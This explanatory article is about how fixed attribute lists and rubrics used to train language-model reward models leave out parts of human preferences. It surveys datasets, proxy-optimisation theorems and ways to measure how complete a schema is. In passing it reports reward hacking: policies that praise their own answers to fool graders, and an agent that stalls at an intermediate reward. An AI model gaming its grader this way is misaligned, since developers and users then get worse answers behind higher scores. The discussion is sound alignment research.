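# Detecting what a fixed list of attributes leaves out of human preferences

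## What is a fixed attribute schema, and what happens to considerations it does not name?

An attribute schema is a fixed list of named qualities, such as correctness or brevity, with a rule for combining their scores into one number. Researchers and companies that build AI language models use schemas to grade what a model writes and to train it to produce more of whatever scores highly. School marking schemes work in much the same way, and the field borrowed the word *rubric*, for a checklist of marking criteria, from education.

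People usually care about more attributes than a list includes. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump in their neck wants a correct and clear answer, and probably also one that does not frighten them needlessly. If the schema lists only correctness and clarity, a calm answer and an alarming one can get the same score. Calmness is then an unlisted attribute, and its absence is an omission if people would, on reflection, want it to count. Omissions are hard to detect because a schema's score and a person's verdict can differ for several reasons unrelated to omissions.

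### How preferences become training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of fitting a language model to what people want, and it begins with pairwise preference data. A person reads a prompt and two responses, then marks the better response. After many thousands of comparisons, the developer knows which responses people preferred but usually doesn't know why.

The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from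 0 to 1, so equal scores mean an even chance, and a large gap means people will almost certainly prefer the response with the higher score.

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model to train another model, called the policy, which researchers treat as a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, maximises the average reward minus a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Even so, training can end in reward hacking, where the score rises while the responses get worse by a more reliable standard.

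### Attribute ratings, labelled outputs and rubrics

With a single number to look at, a developer cannot easily tell what the reward model is rewarding. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, worried about length in particular: a model that learns from unexplained preferences may come to treat long answers as helpful ones. Their remedy was to ask raters for the parts as well as the whole. About 200 annotators in the United States rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

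- helpfulness, meaning how useful the response is overall
- correctness, which covers factual errors and also whether the response includes everything the instruction asked for
- coherence, meaning that the response is consistent and easy to follow
- complexity, from words a child would understand to the language of an expert
- verbosity, or how much detail there is beyond the point

Helpfulness is a verdict on the whole response, and the other four attributes help explain it. The Nvidia team considered including creativity and humour, which an earlier dataset had recorded, but left them out because they suit story writing and can do harm in a formal business setting. That choice is reasonable for an average prompt, but it omits qualities that matter to someone who wants a limerick. The team described its set of factors as "not exhaustive".

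A year later, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built the attributes into the reward model in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. Their model, ArmoRM, has 19 labeled outputs instead of a single score, and it learned them from eight existing datasets of ratings.

| Where the ratings came from | ArmoRM's outputs |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
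| UltraFeedback | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| BeaverTails | safety |
| Prometheus, Capybara, OpenOrca | one general quality score each |

The 19 attributes cover less than one might expect, because helpfulness appears twice, four outputs are general scores under different names, and five apply only to computer code. A small extra network reads the prompt and sets the weights, which are never negative and add up to one. The list of attributes stays fixed while the weights vary from prompt to prompt, because safety should matter a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when somebody wants help with algebra.

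Rubrics also let the named attributes vary from question to question. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had a language model write a separate checklist for each of about 20,000 medical questions, working from a reference answer. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 50-year-old man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. Its rubric has seven items. Applying the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents each carry a weight of 5. Explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first carries 4, showing the arithmetic and using the patient's own data carry 3 each, and interpreting the base deficit carries 2. The last item subtracts a point if the response leaves out the risks of correcting too fast. No item covers whether the response tells the doctor to look for the cause of the acidosis or to test the blood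 again before giving more bicarbonate, though a physician might well want both.

To turn a rubric into a reward, a verifier decides for each criterion whether the response meets it. The verifier is usually another language model. With $c_j$ equal to 1 for a criterion met and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ for its weight, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Other teams use variations of this method. *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for long research answers, allows half marks. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) pairs the judge model with small programs, because language models are bad at checks such as whether the letter R occurs three times. For *PRBench* (2025), experts in finance and law wrote the criteria and gave them weights from −10 to 10. An independent expert then marked each criterion as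 valid or not, and agreement was 93.9%. That is a good result for the written criteria, but this check does not test whether any criteria are missing.

A rubric of this sort is still a fixed schema in that its author chooses the criteria before the policy writes anything. *RubricBench* (2026) requires annotators to draft the criteria without seeing any responses, so that they don't tailor the list to those responses.

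HelpSteer and ArmoRM now matter more as the starting point for later work than as working tools, though researchers still use them as test material. *ORBIT* (2026) uses HelpSteer's attributes to test a method for steering a model's behaviour, and *reward-lens* (2026) examines how ArmoRM's scores form inside the network. New work on training has largely moved to rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) dates the use of rubrics as scalable reward signals to 2025 and 2026, and describes newer systems in which the model writes and revises its own criteria. In a typical recent setup, *Autorubric* (2026) trains on prompts that each have about seven yes/no criteria written by experts.

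### Why designers use lists

A list of attributes makes a score easier to understand and adjust. Wang, Xiong and colleagues describe a hypothetical response whose high score comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. With a separate output for each attribute, a developer can see the bias toward length and correct it by moving all the weight to helpfulness. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the same two reasons for using rubrics, which they call interpretability and controllability.

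Checking also gets easier, because a small model that cannot reliably rate the quality of a medical answer can often detect whether it includes a dose. When Gunjal and colleagues gave judge models of various sizes a rubric, all of them got better at picking the answer a practitioner had approved, and the smallest improved most. Scoring each response separately also saves human raters effort, because the work grows in proportion to the number of responses rather than to its square, as it does when they compare every pair.

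Zhang, Liu and colleagues point out that good attribute ratings are harder to collect than simple choices between two responses. Writing criteria can also take a lot of work. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria to cover 5,000 conversations. Partly because of this effort, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) looks for readable features in a reward model's internal activity instead of asking people to rate attributes.

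Results so far favour training with lists of criteria. Gunjal and colleagues report a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over training on a judge's overall 1-to-10 rating. But HealthBench itself grades answers against a checklist of physicians' criteria, so the gain provides little evidence about qualities missing from both that checklist and the training rubrics. On a multiple-choice science test, which is scored without a rubric, the gain was up to 7%.

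### Value on the list and off it

Suppose that the value of a response is a weighted sum over everything people care about in it. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, split that sum into the part a rubric covers and the part it does not. Write $f_L$ for the response's marks on the listed attributes and $f_U$ for its marks on the unlisted ones, with $w_L$ and $w_U$ for how much each attribute matters. Then

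$$U = w_L\cdot f_L + w_U\cdot f_U,$$

where $U$ on its own is the total value and the subscript $U$ stands for "unlisted". The schema score is only $R = w_L\cdot f_L$. For two responses $a$ and $b$,

$$U(a)-U(b) = \big[R(a)-R(b)\big] + w_U\cdot\big[f_U(a)-f_U(b)\big].$$

If they tie on the list, the first bracket is zero and the whole difference in value comes from attributes outside the schema.

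Rezaei and colleagues illustrate this with the question "How can I test for carbon dioxide?" The rubric's only criterion, worth 9 points, is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers both mention this. Answer A adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and answer B adds that the white solid dissolves slightly in acid. Rezaei and colleagues consider A's addition desirable and B's accurate but unnecessary. If telling the reader how to interpret a positive result were worth 3 points and keeping to the question were worth 2 (both numbers are invented), then $U(A)=9+3+2=14$ and $U(B)=9+0+0=9$, but $R=9$ for both. Training on $R$ would therefore not shift the policy from B towards A.

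In the example, A's extra sentence is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. If we add a third unlisted attribute, that every statement be true, and make it worth 6 points, B wins by 15 to 14. A developer who added the other two missing attributes to the rubric but not this one would have ranked the answers in the wrong order.

An attribute with no weight in the score can still increase along with one that has weight. Before correction, most of ArmoRM's outputs rose with verbosity, so a policy could have raised its honesty or correctness scores partly by writing more. Wang, Xiong and colleagues removed this link by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each output. Whether an omission does harm therefore depends on what happens to the unlisted attribute as the listed ones improve. Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in each training step is at most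 the sum of the absolute unlisted weights, times a factor for how sharply the policy responds to changes in its parameters. Large unlisted weights therefore make a large error possible but don't guarantee one.

A judge model can also take unlisted considerations into account. In one version of their method, Gunjal and colleagues gave the judge the full rubric and asked for a single rating of the response, without summing scores. This version gave the best results overall. They cite the brittleness of fixed weights as a reason, but it may also have helped that a judge rating the whole response can react to things the rubric leaves out. However, Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that explicit criteria can lead a judge to ignore everything else.

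### Five reasons why a score and a judgment disagree

A holistic judgment is a person's verdict on the whole outcome, made without the list. When it conflicts with the schema score, the schema may have omitted something, but there are other possible explanations. The annotation guidelines in *RubricBench* mention a request for a walking tour for the elderly, which implies rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request doesn't mention them. A schema might score such tours on their sights, walking distance and price. A woman planning a day for her parents might then prefer tour B even though the schema scores tour A higher.

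She may prefer B because it has benches along the way, which the schema omits. Gunjal and colleagues saw the effect of such omissions when they trained a model on one generic list for every prompt, with items such as concision and correct information. It did worse than models trained on prompt-specific rubrics, which they attribute to requirements that the generic items missed. Prompt-specific rubrics have gaps too. *C2* (2026) lists "missing key constraints" among the error types it found in machine-written rubrics. It is hard to measure how complete such lists are. Viswanathan and colleagues compared two ways of generating checklists. When they rated 50 checklists themselves, one method scored higher on comprehensiveness, 82 to 74. When a language model rated a larger set, the same method scored lower, 64.8 to 69.2.

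Or the schema may have every attribute she cares about but the wrong weights, with too much for sights and too little for distance. Weights that suit one set of responses may not suit another. In the original HelpSteer data, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.26 with verbosity and 0.85 with correctness. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a later dataset with the same five attributes, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.94. But getting the weights slightly wrong does not always matter much. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained model scored 38.8% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% with the labels.

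The rule for combining attributes can be wrong even when the weights are sensible. Tour A has splendid sights and an eight-kilometre walk. In a weighted sum, the sights make up for the distance, but nothing can if the parents cannot walk that far. Viswanathan and colleagues define a response as acceptable only if it passes every item on a checklist, but they train on a weighted average, which lets good scores on some items offset a failure on another. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object that sums give the same reward to very different patterns of passes and failures. They treat the pattern as evidence about one underlying quality, much as one might infer a pupil's ability from which exam questions she got right. Across four test sets, their method scored 1.7 points above a standard training method.

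The verifier may also have misjudged an attribute that is on the list. Perhaps tour A's description called the walk "gentle" and the verifier gave it full marks for distance. Rezaei and colleagues cite a similar case from rubric training, in which policies learned to praise their own answers as relevant and graders often accepted this praise. Vague criteria make such errors more likely. *C2* reports ambiguous criteria in 33.8% of 80 rubrics from an untrained generator, and in 5.0% after training.

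Finally, the judgment itself may be noisy. The woman might choose tour A if someone asked her again tomorrow. For HelpSteer, three volunteers per prompt ranked the responses of three models, and their agreement was 0.383 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that disagreement may reflect real differences in taste, but a schema that gives each response a single score can't match all three volunteers when they disagree.

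A new attribute is needed only when the schema has omitted one. If a verifier scores an existing attribute incorrectly, adding another makes the list longer without fixing the error. The explanations are hard to separate in practice because they all contribute to the same residual, the difference between the judgment and what the schema score predicts for it. In HelpSteer, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together account for 73.0% of the variance in rated helpfulness. The other 27% cannot all be attributed to unlisted attributes. The regression chose the best single set of weights, which removed part of the error due to weighting, but the residual still includes the effects of weights that should change with the prompt, attributes that do not simply add up, careless ratings and inconsistent raters.

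## When does leaving an attribute out do harm?

Leaving an attribute out often does no harm in existing data, because good qualities tend to occur together. A doctor who explains a lump in the neck clearly has probably also taken care not to frighten the patient, so a schema that lists clarity but not calmness can rank existing answers almost exactly as patients would. The omission does harm when a model learns to write clear answers that lack calmness.

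### How a listed attribute absorbs a missing one

Statisticians call this effect omitted-variable bias. Take one listed attribute and one unlisted attribute, and let the value of a response be $U = w_L f_L + w_U f_U$, as before. Suppose that in existing responses the unlisted attribute follows the listed one, apart from some variation $e$ that is uncorrelated with it:

$$f_U = c + \gamma f_L + e.$$

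Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$U = w_U c + (w_L + \gamma w_U)\,f_L + w_U e.$$

Regressing people's judgments on the listed attribute alone therefore gives it a weight of $w_L + \gamma w_U$. The extra $\gamma w_U$ is the weight of the missing attribute times the amount of it that usually comes with one more unit of the listed one. It is zero if people don't care about the missing attribute or if the two attributes are uncorrelated.

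An invented example shows how well this can hide an omission. Suppose each unit of clarity adds 2 to an answer's value, each unit of calmness adds 3, and calmness usually rises by 0.8 with each unit of clarity. Calmness otherwise varies little, with a standard deviation of 0.2, compared with 1 for clarity. A regression on clarity alone gives it a weight of 4.4 and explains about 98% of the variation in value. Nothing in these data suggests that the list is incomplete. Now suppose a model makes its answer one unit clearer but one unit less calm by naming the worst possible diagnosis in the first sentence. The score rises by 4.4, while the answer's value falls by 1.

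The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If clearer answers were usually more alarming ($\gamma = -0.8$), the fitted weight on clarity would be −0.4. Training on that weight would make answers less clear, even though people want them clearer.

When experts set the weights by hand, as they often do for rubrics, the weights on the listed attributes don't pick up the effects of omitted ones. A correlation between a listed attribute and an omitted one can still help for a while. If clarity is listed and calmness isn't, a policy that becomes clearer in the usual way will become calmer too. How long this lasts depends on why the attributes go together. A shorter answer takes less time to read however the model shortens it, so a schema that rewards brevity can safely leave out reading time. But clarity and calmness go together only because careful doctors write both clearly and calmly, and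 a model rewarded for clarity alone may write clearly without being calm.

A schema score is a proxy, a measure that stands in for what people want (the target). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation between proxy and target in existing data does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the target. It adds that not every proxy is harmful, because the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

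### Yudkowsky's fragility argument

*Value is Fragile* (2009), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes the best-known informal argument that omissions are dangerous. It predates all the training methods described so far. Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human values in detail. For example, a powerful AI with every human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, might spend eternity replaying a single excellent experience. He claimed that several different omissions would do this much harm, not that every omission would.

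The argument gives no general way to tell an omission that does serious harm from one that does little. It also assumes an AI that pursues its goals with enormous power, which a model that answers medical questions does not have. Determining when an omission does harm requires a model of what the missing attribute competes with.

### A model with limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models the state of the world as $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1,\dots,s_L)$. People's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s)\le 0$ are possible, where the cost function $C$ also increases with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a lower bound $b_i$.

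A designer then gives an AI system a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes. The system changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the system works, so their main results hold for any optimisation method.

One example of the model is a feed that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement because they are easier to measure than well-being. As the feed optimizes this proxy, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

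If the proxy is revenue plus engagement, it is highest when each is about 7.1 and the two unlisted attributes are at zero. Total utility is then 14.1, compared with 20 for a feed with 5 of each attribute. The loss is limited because the unlisted attributes cannot fall below zero.

**Theorem 1.** If the state converges while the system maximises a continuous, strictly increasing proxy, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lower bound.

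To prove this, suppose the system has maximized the proxy while some omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly frees resources that the system can use to increase a listed attribute. This raises the proxy, so it was not at its maximum.

This result depends on every attribute using some of the same resources, which is often true of text. A sentence of reassurance takes up space, and careful wording can make a diagnosis less direct. But if a model can make an answer calmer without giving up anything on the list, making it less calm wouldn't improve any listed attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also note that an omitted attribute ending at its minimum need not be bad, since it might matter very little.

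Their second theorem describes when the loss can become arbitrarily large. It uses compact sets, which for attributes like these are sets that include their boundary and don't extend forever in any direction.

**Theorem 2.** Without the lower bounds, the set of states with $C(s)\le 0$ and utility at least $u$ is compact for every $u$ if and only if the following holds: for every $u$, every continuous, strictly increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute, and every attribute it omits, maximising the proxy eventually takes utility to $u$ or below, provided that the omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough.

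Compactness implies that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, so one of the states with utility at least $u$ must have the highest proxy score. From there, the system can still lower an omitted attribute and raise a listed one, if the lower bound allows it. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with utility at least $u$, so its utility must be below $u$. A system that keeps raising the proxy will end up in states like this.

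### The same proxy with two different constraints

Suppose that people care equally about two attributes, so that $U = x + y$, and the proxy is $x$ alone. Let the constraint be $e^x + e^y \le 2$. The best possible state is $(0,0)$, where utility is 0. From there, the system can raise $x$ only by lowering $y$:

| $y$ | highest possible $x$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| −2 | 0.62 | −1.38 |
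| −5 | 0.69 | −4.31 |
| −10 | 0.69 | −9.31 |

$x$ can never exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.693, however low $y$ goes. Lowering $y$ from $-5$ to $-10$ raises the proxy by only about 0.003, but a system that optimizes only the proxy will still do it.

If the constraint is instead $x + y \le 0$ and the system starts again from $(0,0)$, it can raise $x$ to 5 by lowering $y$ to −5, which leaves utility at 0. The states with $x+y\le 0$ and $x+y\ge u$ form an infinitely long strip, so the set is not compact. Raising the proxy need not reduce utility here, although it still could. A wasteful system might lower $y$ by two units for every unit it adds to $x$, so utility would fall as the proxy rose.

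The two cases differ in how much utility a unit of resources buys. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this the sensitivity of an attribute and define it as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}.$$

With the constraint $x+y\le 0$, both sensitivities are always 1, so moving resources from $y$ to $x$ changes nothing. With the exponential constraint, the sensitivities are $e^{-x}$ and $e^{-y}$. At $y=-5$, the sensitivity of $x$ is about 0.5 and that of $y$ is about 148, so resources would do roughly 300 times as much good if the system spent them on $y$ instead of $x$.

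Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the set is compact under three conditions. Each attribute's sensitivity must never rise as the attribute increases, and must eventually approach zero. Both $U$ and $C$ must be sums of separate terms, one for each attribute. The marginal cost of every attribute must stay above some positive number. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The exponential example fails the last one, because the marginal cost of $y$ approaches zero as $y$ falls, but the set is still compact.

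### Is compactness the right test?

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem guarantees a large loss only when the lower bounds are low enough. In his example, utility is $U=x+y$, the proxy is $x$, the constraint is $2^x+2^y\le 20$, and neither attribute can fall below zero. Maximising the proxy leads to $y=0$ and $x\approx4.25$, for a utility of about 4.25. This is a loss if people started at $(3,3)$, with a utility of 6, but a slight gain if they started at $(2,2)$, with a utility of 4, even though compactness holds in both cases.

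The condition is too strong because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Rescaling the utilities in this example to lie between 0 and 1 would not change which states people prefer. The system would still go to the same corner, but the set would no longer be compact.

Neth proposes two other conditions, Minimal Balance and Actual Balance. Under Minimal Balance, every state that is best for people has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum, so maximising the proxy cannot lead to a best state. Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's, so maximising the proxy will eventually make people worse off than if nobody had optimised anything.

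A developer can use Actual Balance to test each candidate for the list. To test calmness, the developer can compare the answer patients get now about the lump with one that is as alarming as the model could make it, but as good as possible in every other way. If patients would prefer the current answer, and if calmness competes with the listed attributes, then leaving calmness out will eventually do harm. Humour probably doesn't meet this condition, because a medical answer with no jokes is not worse than what patients get now.

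The size of the loss matters too. Neth defines the ideal loss as the utility of the best possible state minus that of the state the proxy leads to. The actual loss starts from the utility of the current state instead. In his example the ideal loss is about 2.4, while the actual loss is 1.75 for people who started at $(3,3)$ and −0.25, a gain, for those who started at $(2,2)$. Finding and using the full utility function is worth it when doing so uses up no more utility than the ideal loss, so a proxy that improves on the current state may still be worth replacing.

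These conditions describe the end of optimisation, which a developer who stops early may never reach. They don't show how quickly harm develops.

### What if the list includes everything?

Neth also points out that real proxies don't have to omit any attributes. A proxy might include every attribute but combine them too simply, such as by adding them up unweighted because nobody knows the right weights. Or it might measure something that people don't value but that usually accompanies what they do value. Neth argues that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doesn't directly cover these cases, though he still considers proxies that omit attributes worth studying because some attributes are very hard to measure.

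*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies tradeoff proxies, which increase with every attribute people care about but may exchange one attribute for another at the wrong rate. The paper calls a proxy $\eta$-catastrophic if sufficiently strong optimisation always brings expected human value to $\eta$ or below, whatever the starting point and the method of optimisation.

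The paper's result concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. If the set of possible states is bounded, an $\eta$-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some state on the frontier has a value of $\eta$ or less. The paper's example is an AI system that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. For some ways of combining the two, the best outcome is as many meals as possible and no satisfaction.

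A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst state of all only if that state is on the frontier. Cross and colleagues show that this requires an unusual set of possibilities, in which some state is neither better on every attribute nor worse on every attribute than any other. They describe such cases as possible but "not terribly natural".

When compactness holds and the lower bounds are low enough, every proxy that omits an attribute leads to a large loss, but only some proxies that include every attribute do. In the exponential example, suppose the proxy is $ax+by$ instead of $x$ alone. With equal weights, it leads to the best state. With $a$ twice as large as $b$, it leads to about $(0.29,-0.41)$, where utility is −0.12. With $a$ 99 times as large, utility is −3.2. If $y$ cannot go below −10, the weight on $x$ would have to be about 44,000 times the weight on $y$ to push $y$ to that bound, whereas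 leaving $y$ out pushes it there with any positive weight on $x$. In this example, adding the missing attribute with even a rough weight avoids most of the loss.

Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that agree with human values almost everywhere. One example is a railway junction whose two switches give four possible settings. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the 0 is a crash. A proxy could match the first three values exactly but give the crash a value of 1, and a system that maximised it would choose the crash. In a second model, where states vary continuously, they prove that a catastrophic proxy exists however strict the limits on how often and how much it may differ from human values on a sample. The proof constructs one by adding a thin spike to the true value function at the worst state.

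Training may be very unlikely to produce such a spike. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that catastrophic proxies exist, and that estimating how likely such proxies are would require assumptions about which proxies training tends to produce.

### The error in a single training step

These results describe where optimisation ends. Rezaei and colleagues instead look at one step of training, to motivate a method that adds criteria to a rubric while the policy learns. Let $g_U$ be the gradient, meaning the direction and size of the change to the policy's parameters $\theta$, when the reward is the full value $U$. Let $g_R$ be the gradient when the reward is the schema score $R$. In symbols, their limit on the error, Proposition 1, is

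$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert_2\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\rVert^2\big]}\;\lVert w_U\rVert_1 .$$

The square root is the factor for how sharply the policy responds, and the last factor is the total weight of the missing criteria.

One step of the proof gives a tighter limit. Let $Y = w_U\cdot f_U$ be the part of the value that the rubric misses. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the expected gradient, so only variation in $Y$ can cause an error. The standard deviation of $Y$ can therefore replace the total weight in the limit. Suppose the rubric omits one criterion with a weight of 6. The standard deviation is 3 if half of the policy's responses meet the criterion and 0.6 if 99% do. If every response meets it, the standard deviation is zero and the omission causes no error at that point in training. It may cause one later if training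 on the other criteria leads the policy to write responses that fail the omitted one.

A limit on the error does not show that leaving an attribute out does harm. Suppose a list has one attribute, and the missing attribute always rises and falls with it. The two gradients can then differ greatly in length but still point in the same direction. The training algorithm that Rezaei and colleagues use would remove even the difference in length, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses.

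A small error can also do great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a large reward $M$ for reaching its goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the designer mistakenly gives a small reward to a stage on the way to the goal, the agent can collect an average of $M/20$ by staying there. That is more than it would average by going on to the goal, so it never finishes the task. Small errors also add up over repeated training steps if they all push in one direction.

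The effect also depends on which responses receive the wrong reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training and finds that some help. One harmful error is a middling score for a poor response that the policy already writes more often than the best one. If this score is above the policy's average, training can stall around the poor response, even though the best response has a higher score.

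Finally, nobody can calculate the bound for a real rubric, because it depends on the weights of criteria that nobody has written down. Rezaei and colleagues present their method as a step towards tightening the bound and do not claim that it recovers the full set of criteria.

### Limiting change and updating the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two ways to prevent the losses in their model. The simpler is to stop the system from affecting anything outside the list. If every omitted attribute stays at its current value, and the proxy exactly matches how people value the listed attributes in those circumstances, any rise in the proxy raises utility by the same amount. This is difficult because the system would have to leave alone a large set of attributes that nobody has named. The penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point is a rough substitute, since it discourages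 all changes, including good ones.

Another way is to change the list as the world changes. This does not work without further assumptions, because a system might do enormous damage to an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one. Without them, only switching the system off immediately guarantees no loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources that it then spends on listed ones. They also assume that utility has diminishing returns and that each further increase in an attribute takes at least as many resources as the last.

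Under these assumptions, the designer should list the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivities. Near the current state, any increase in the proxy then raises utility, because resources move from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more. The designer checks the system regularly and updates the list when the order of sensitivities changes. If the system changes the world slowly enough between checks, utility is guaranteed to keep rising until the top $J+1$ attributes have equal sensitivities.

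A list that was right at the start of training can become harmful without anyone changing it. In the exponential example, suppose the world starts at $(-2,\,0.5)$, where utility is −1.5. The sensitivity of $x$ is 7.4 and that of $y$ is 0.6, so the designer lists $x$. The system first uses the spare resources to raise $x$ to about −1.05 and then begins to trade $y$ for $x$. Utility rises until the state reaches $(0,0)$, where the sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop. If the designer kept the same proxy, utility would fall from that point on.

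Combining the two approaches gives a stronger result. If the designer always lists the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds all the others fixed, the process converges to the best possible state.

Neth objects that this solution assumes the original problem is already solved. To calculate sensitivities, the designer must be able to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, but people use proxies because they can't do this. The system must also keep certain attributes constant, and these may be impossible to measure. Some machine learning researchers use several proxies at once, but this helps only if at least one of them captures what the others miss.

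A developer can also limit how strongly a system optimises. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known cases of reward hacking have been benign, but explain why this might change with more capable systems. In their example, a humanoid robot with random controls falls over, which is useless but safe, while a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward might rearrange the world to get it. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective that rewards outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the designer provides an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids this and still produces valuable results. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilisers for a similar reason. A quantiliser chooses at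 random from, say, the top 5% of actions instead of always taking the one with the highest score.

Neth suggests a simpler rule, which is to optimise the best proxy available, stop when things start to get worse, and try to build a better proxy before continuing. This may not lead to the best outcome, or even to an improvement, because utility might fall from the start. Someone also has to notice the decline, which can be difficult if the effects are delayed or something else is making things worse at the same time. But the rule doesn't require anyone to measure each attribute. For language models, people's holistic judgments can provide the warning, since a patient may find the new answers worse than the old ones without knowing which attribute is missing.

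## How much of people's holistic judgments does a list explain?

Before training anything, a developer can check for omissions by measuring how often the schema gives a higher score to the response people prefer. This rate is hard to interpret on its own. A schema that matches people's choices on 66% of pairs misses a lot if the best possible model would match 95%, but almost nothing if people are so inconsistent that no model could exceed 68%.

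### Explained share

Economists face the same problem when they judge how well a theory predicts behaviour. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, divide the improvement a theory makes over a naive guess by the largest improvement anyone could make. They call this ratio completeness. The equivalent for a schema is its explained share:

$$\text{explained share}=\frac{\text{schema's accuracy}-\text{chance}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{chance}}.$$

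The ceiling is the accuracy of the best possible model. When people choose between two responses, chance accuracy is 50%. If a schema's accuracy is 66% and the ceiling is 82%, the schema is 16 points above chance and the ceiling is 32 points above it, so the explained share is 16/32, or 50%.

A theory can make large errors and still predict almost as well as its inputs allow. Fudenberg and colleagues tested cumulative prospect theory, an account of how people weigh risks, on 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich. For each of 50 lotteries, the students gave the sure payment they considered equally valuable. The mean squared error was 103.8 for a naive guess and 67.4 for the theory. Even the best possible prediction from a lottery's prizes and odds had an error of 65.6, because students gave different answers for the same lottery. The theory therefore achieved 95% of the possible improvement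 over the naive guess.

That ceiling applies to models that use only the prizes and odds, so it can't show whether other information matters. A second test by Fudenberg and colleagues is closer to the test a schema needs. They asked people online to imitate a fair coin, then predicted the last of eight flips from the first seven. The best rule that used only the number of heads achieved 59% of the improvement possible with the full sequence. Changing the weights or formula couldn't raise that figure, because the rest of the improvement depends on the order of the flips.

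The gap between a schema and its ceiling has two parts. The first is the gap between the schema and the best rule based on the same attribute scores, which a developer can close by changing the weights or the formula. The second is the gap between that rule and the best model that reads the whole response, which takes better scores or new attributes to close.

The share of judgments a list explains also depends on which responses people compare. Fudenberg and colleagues found that one model of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on another, where the simplest strategy was much better than the alternatives. Schemas also do better on lopsided comparisons. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people chose the more empathic of two conversations that a language model had also scored. The odds that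 they agreed with the model rose by about 15% for each extra point of difference between the two scores. A schema's accuracy on lopsided pairs is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on close ones.

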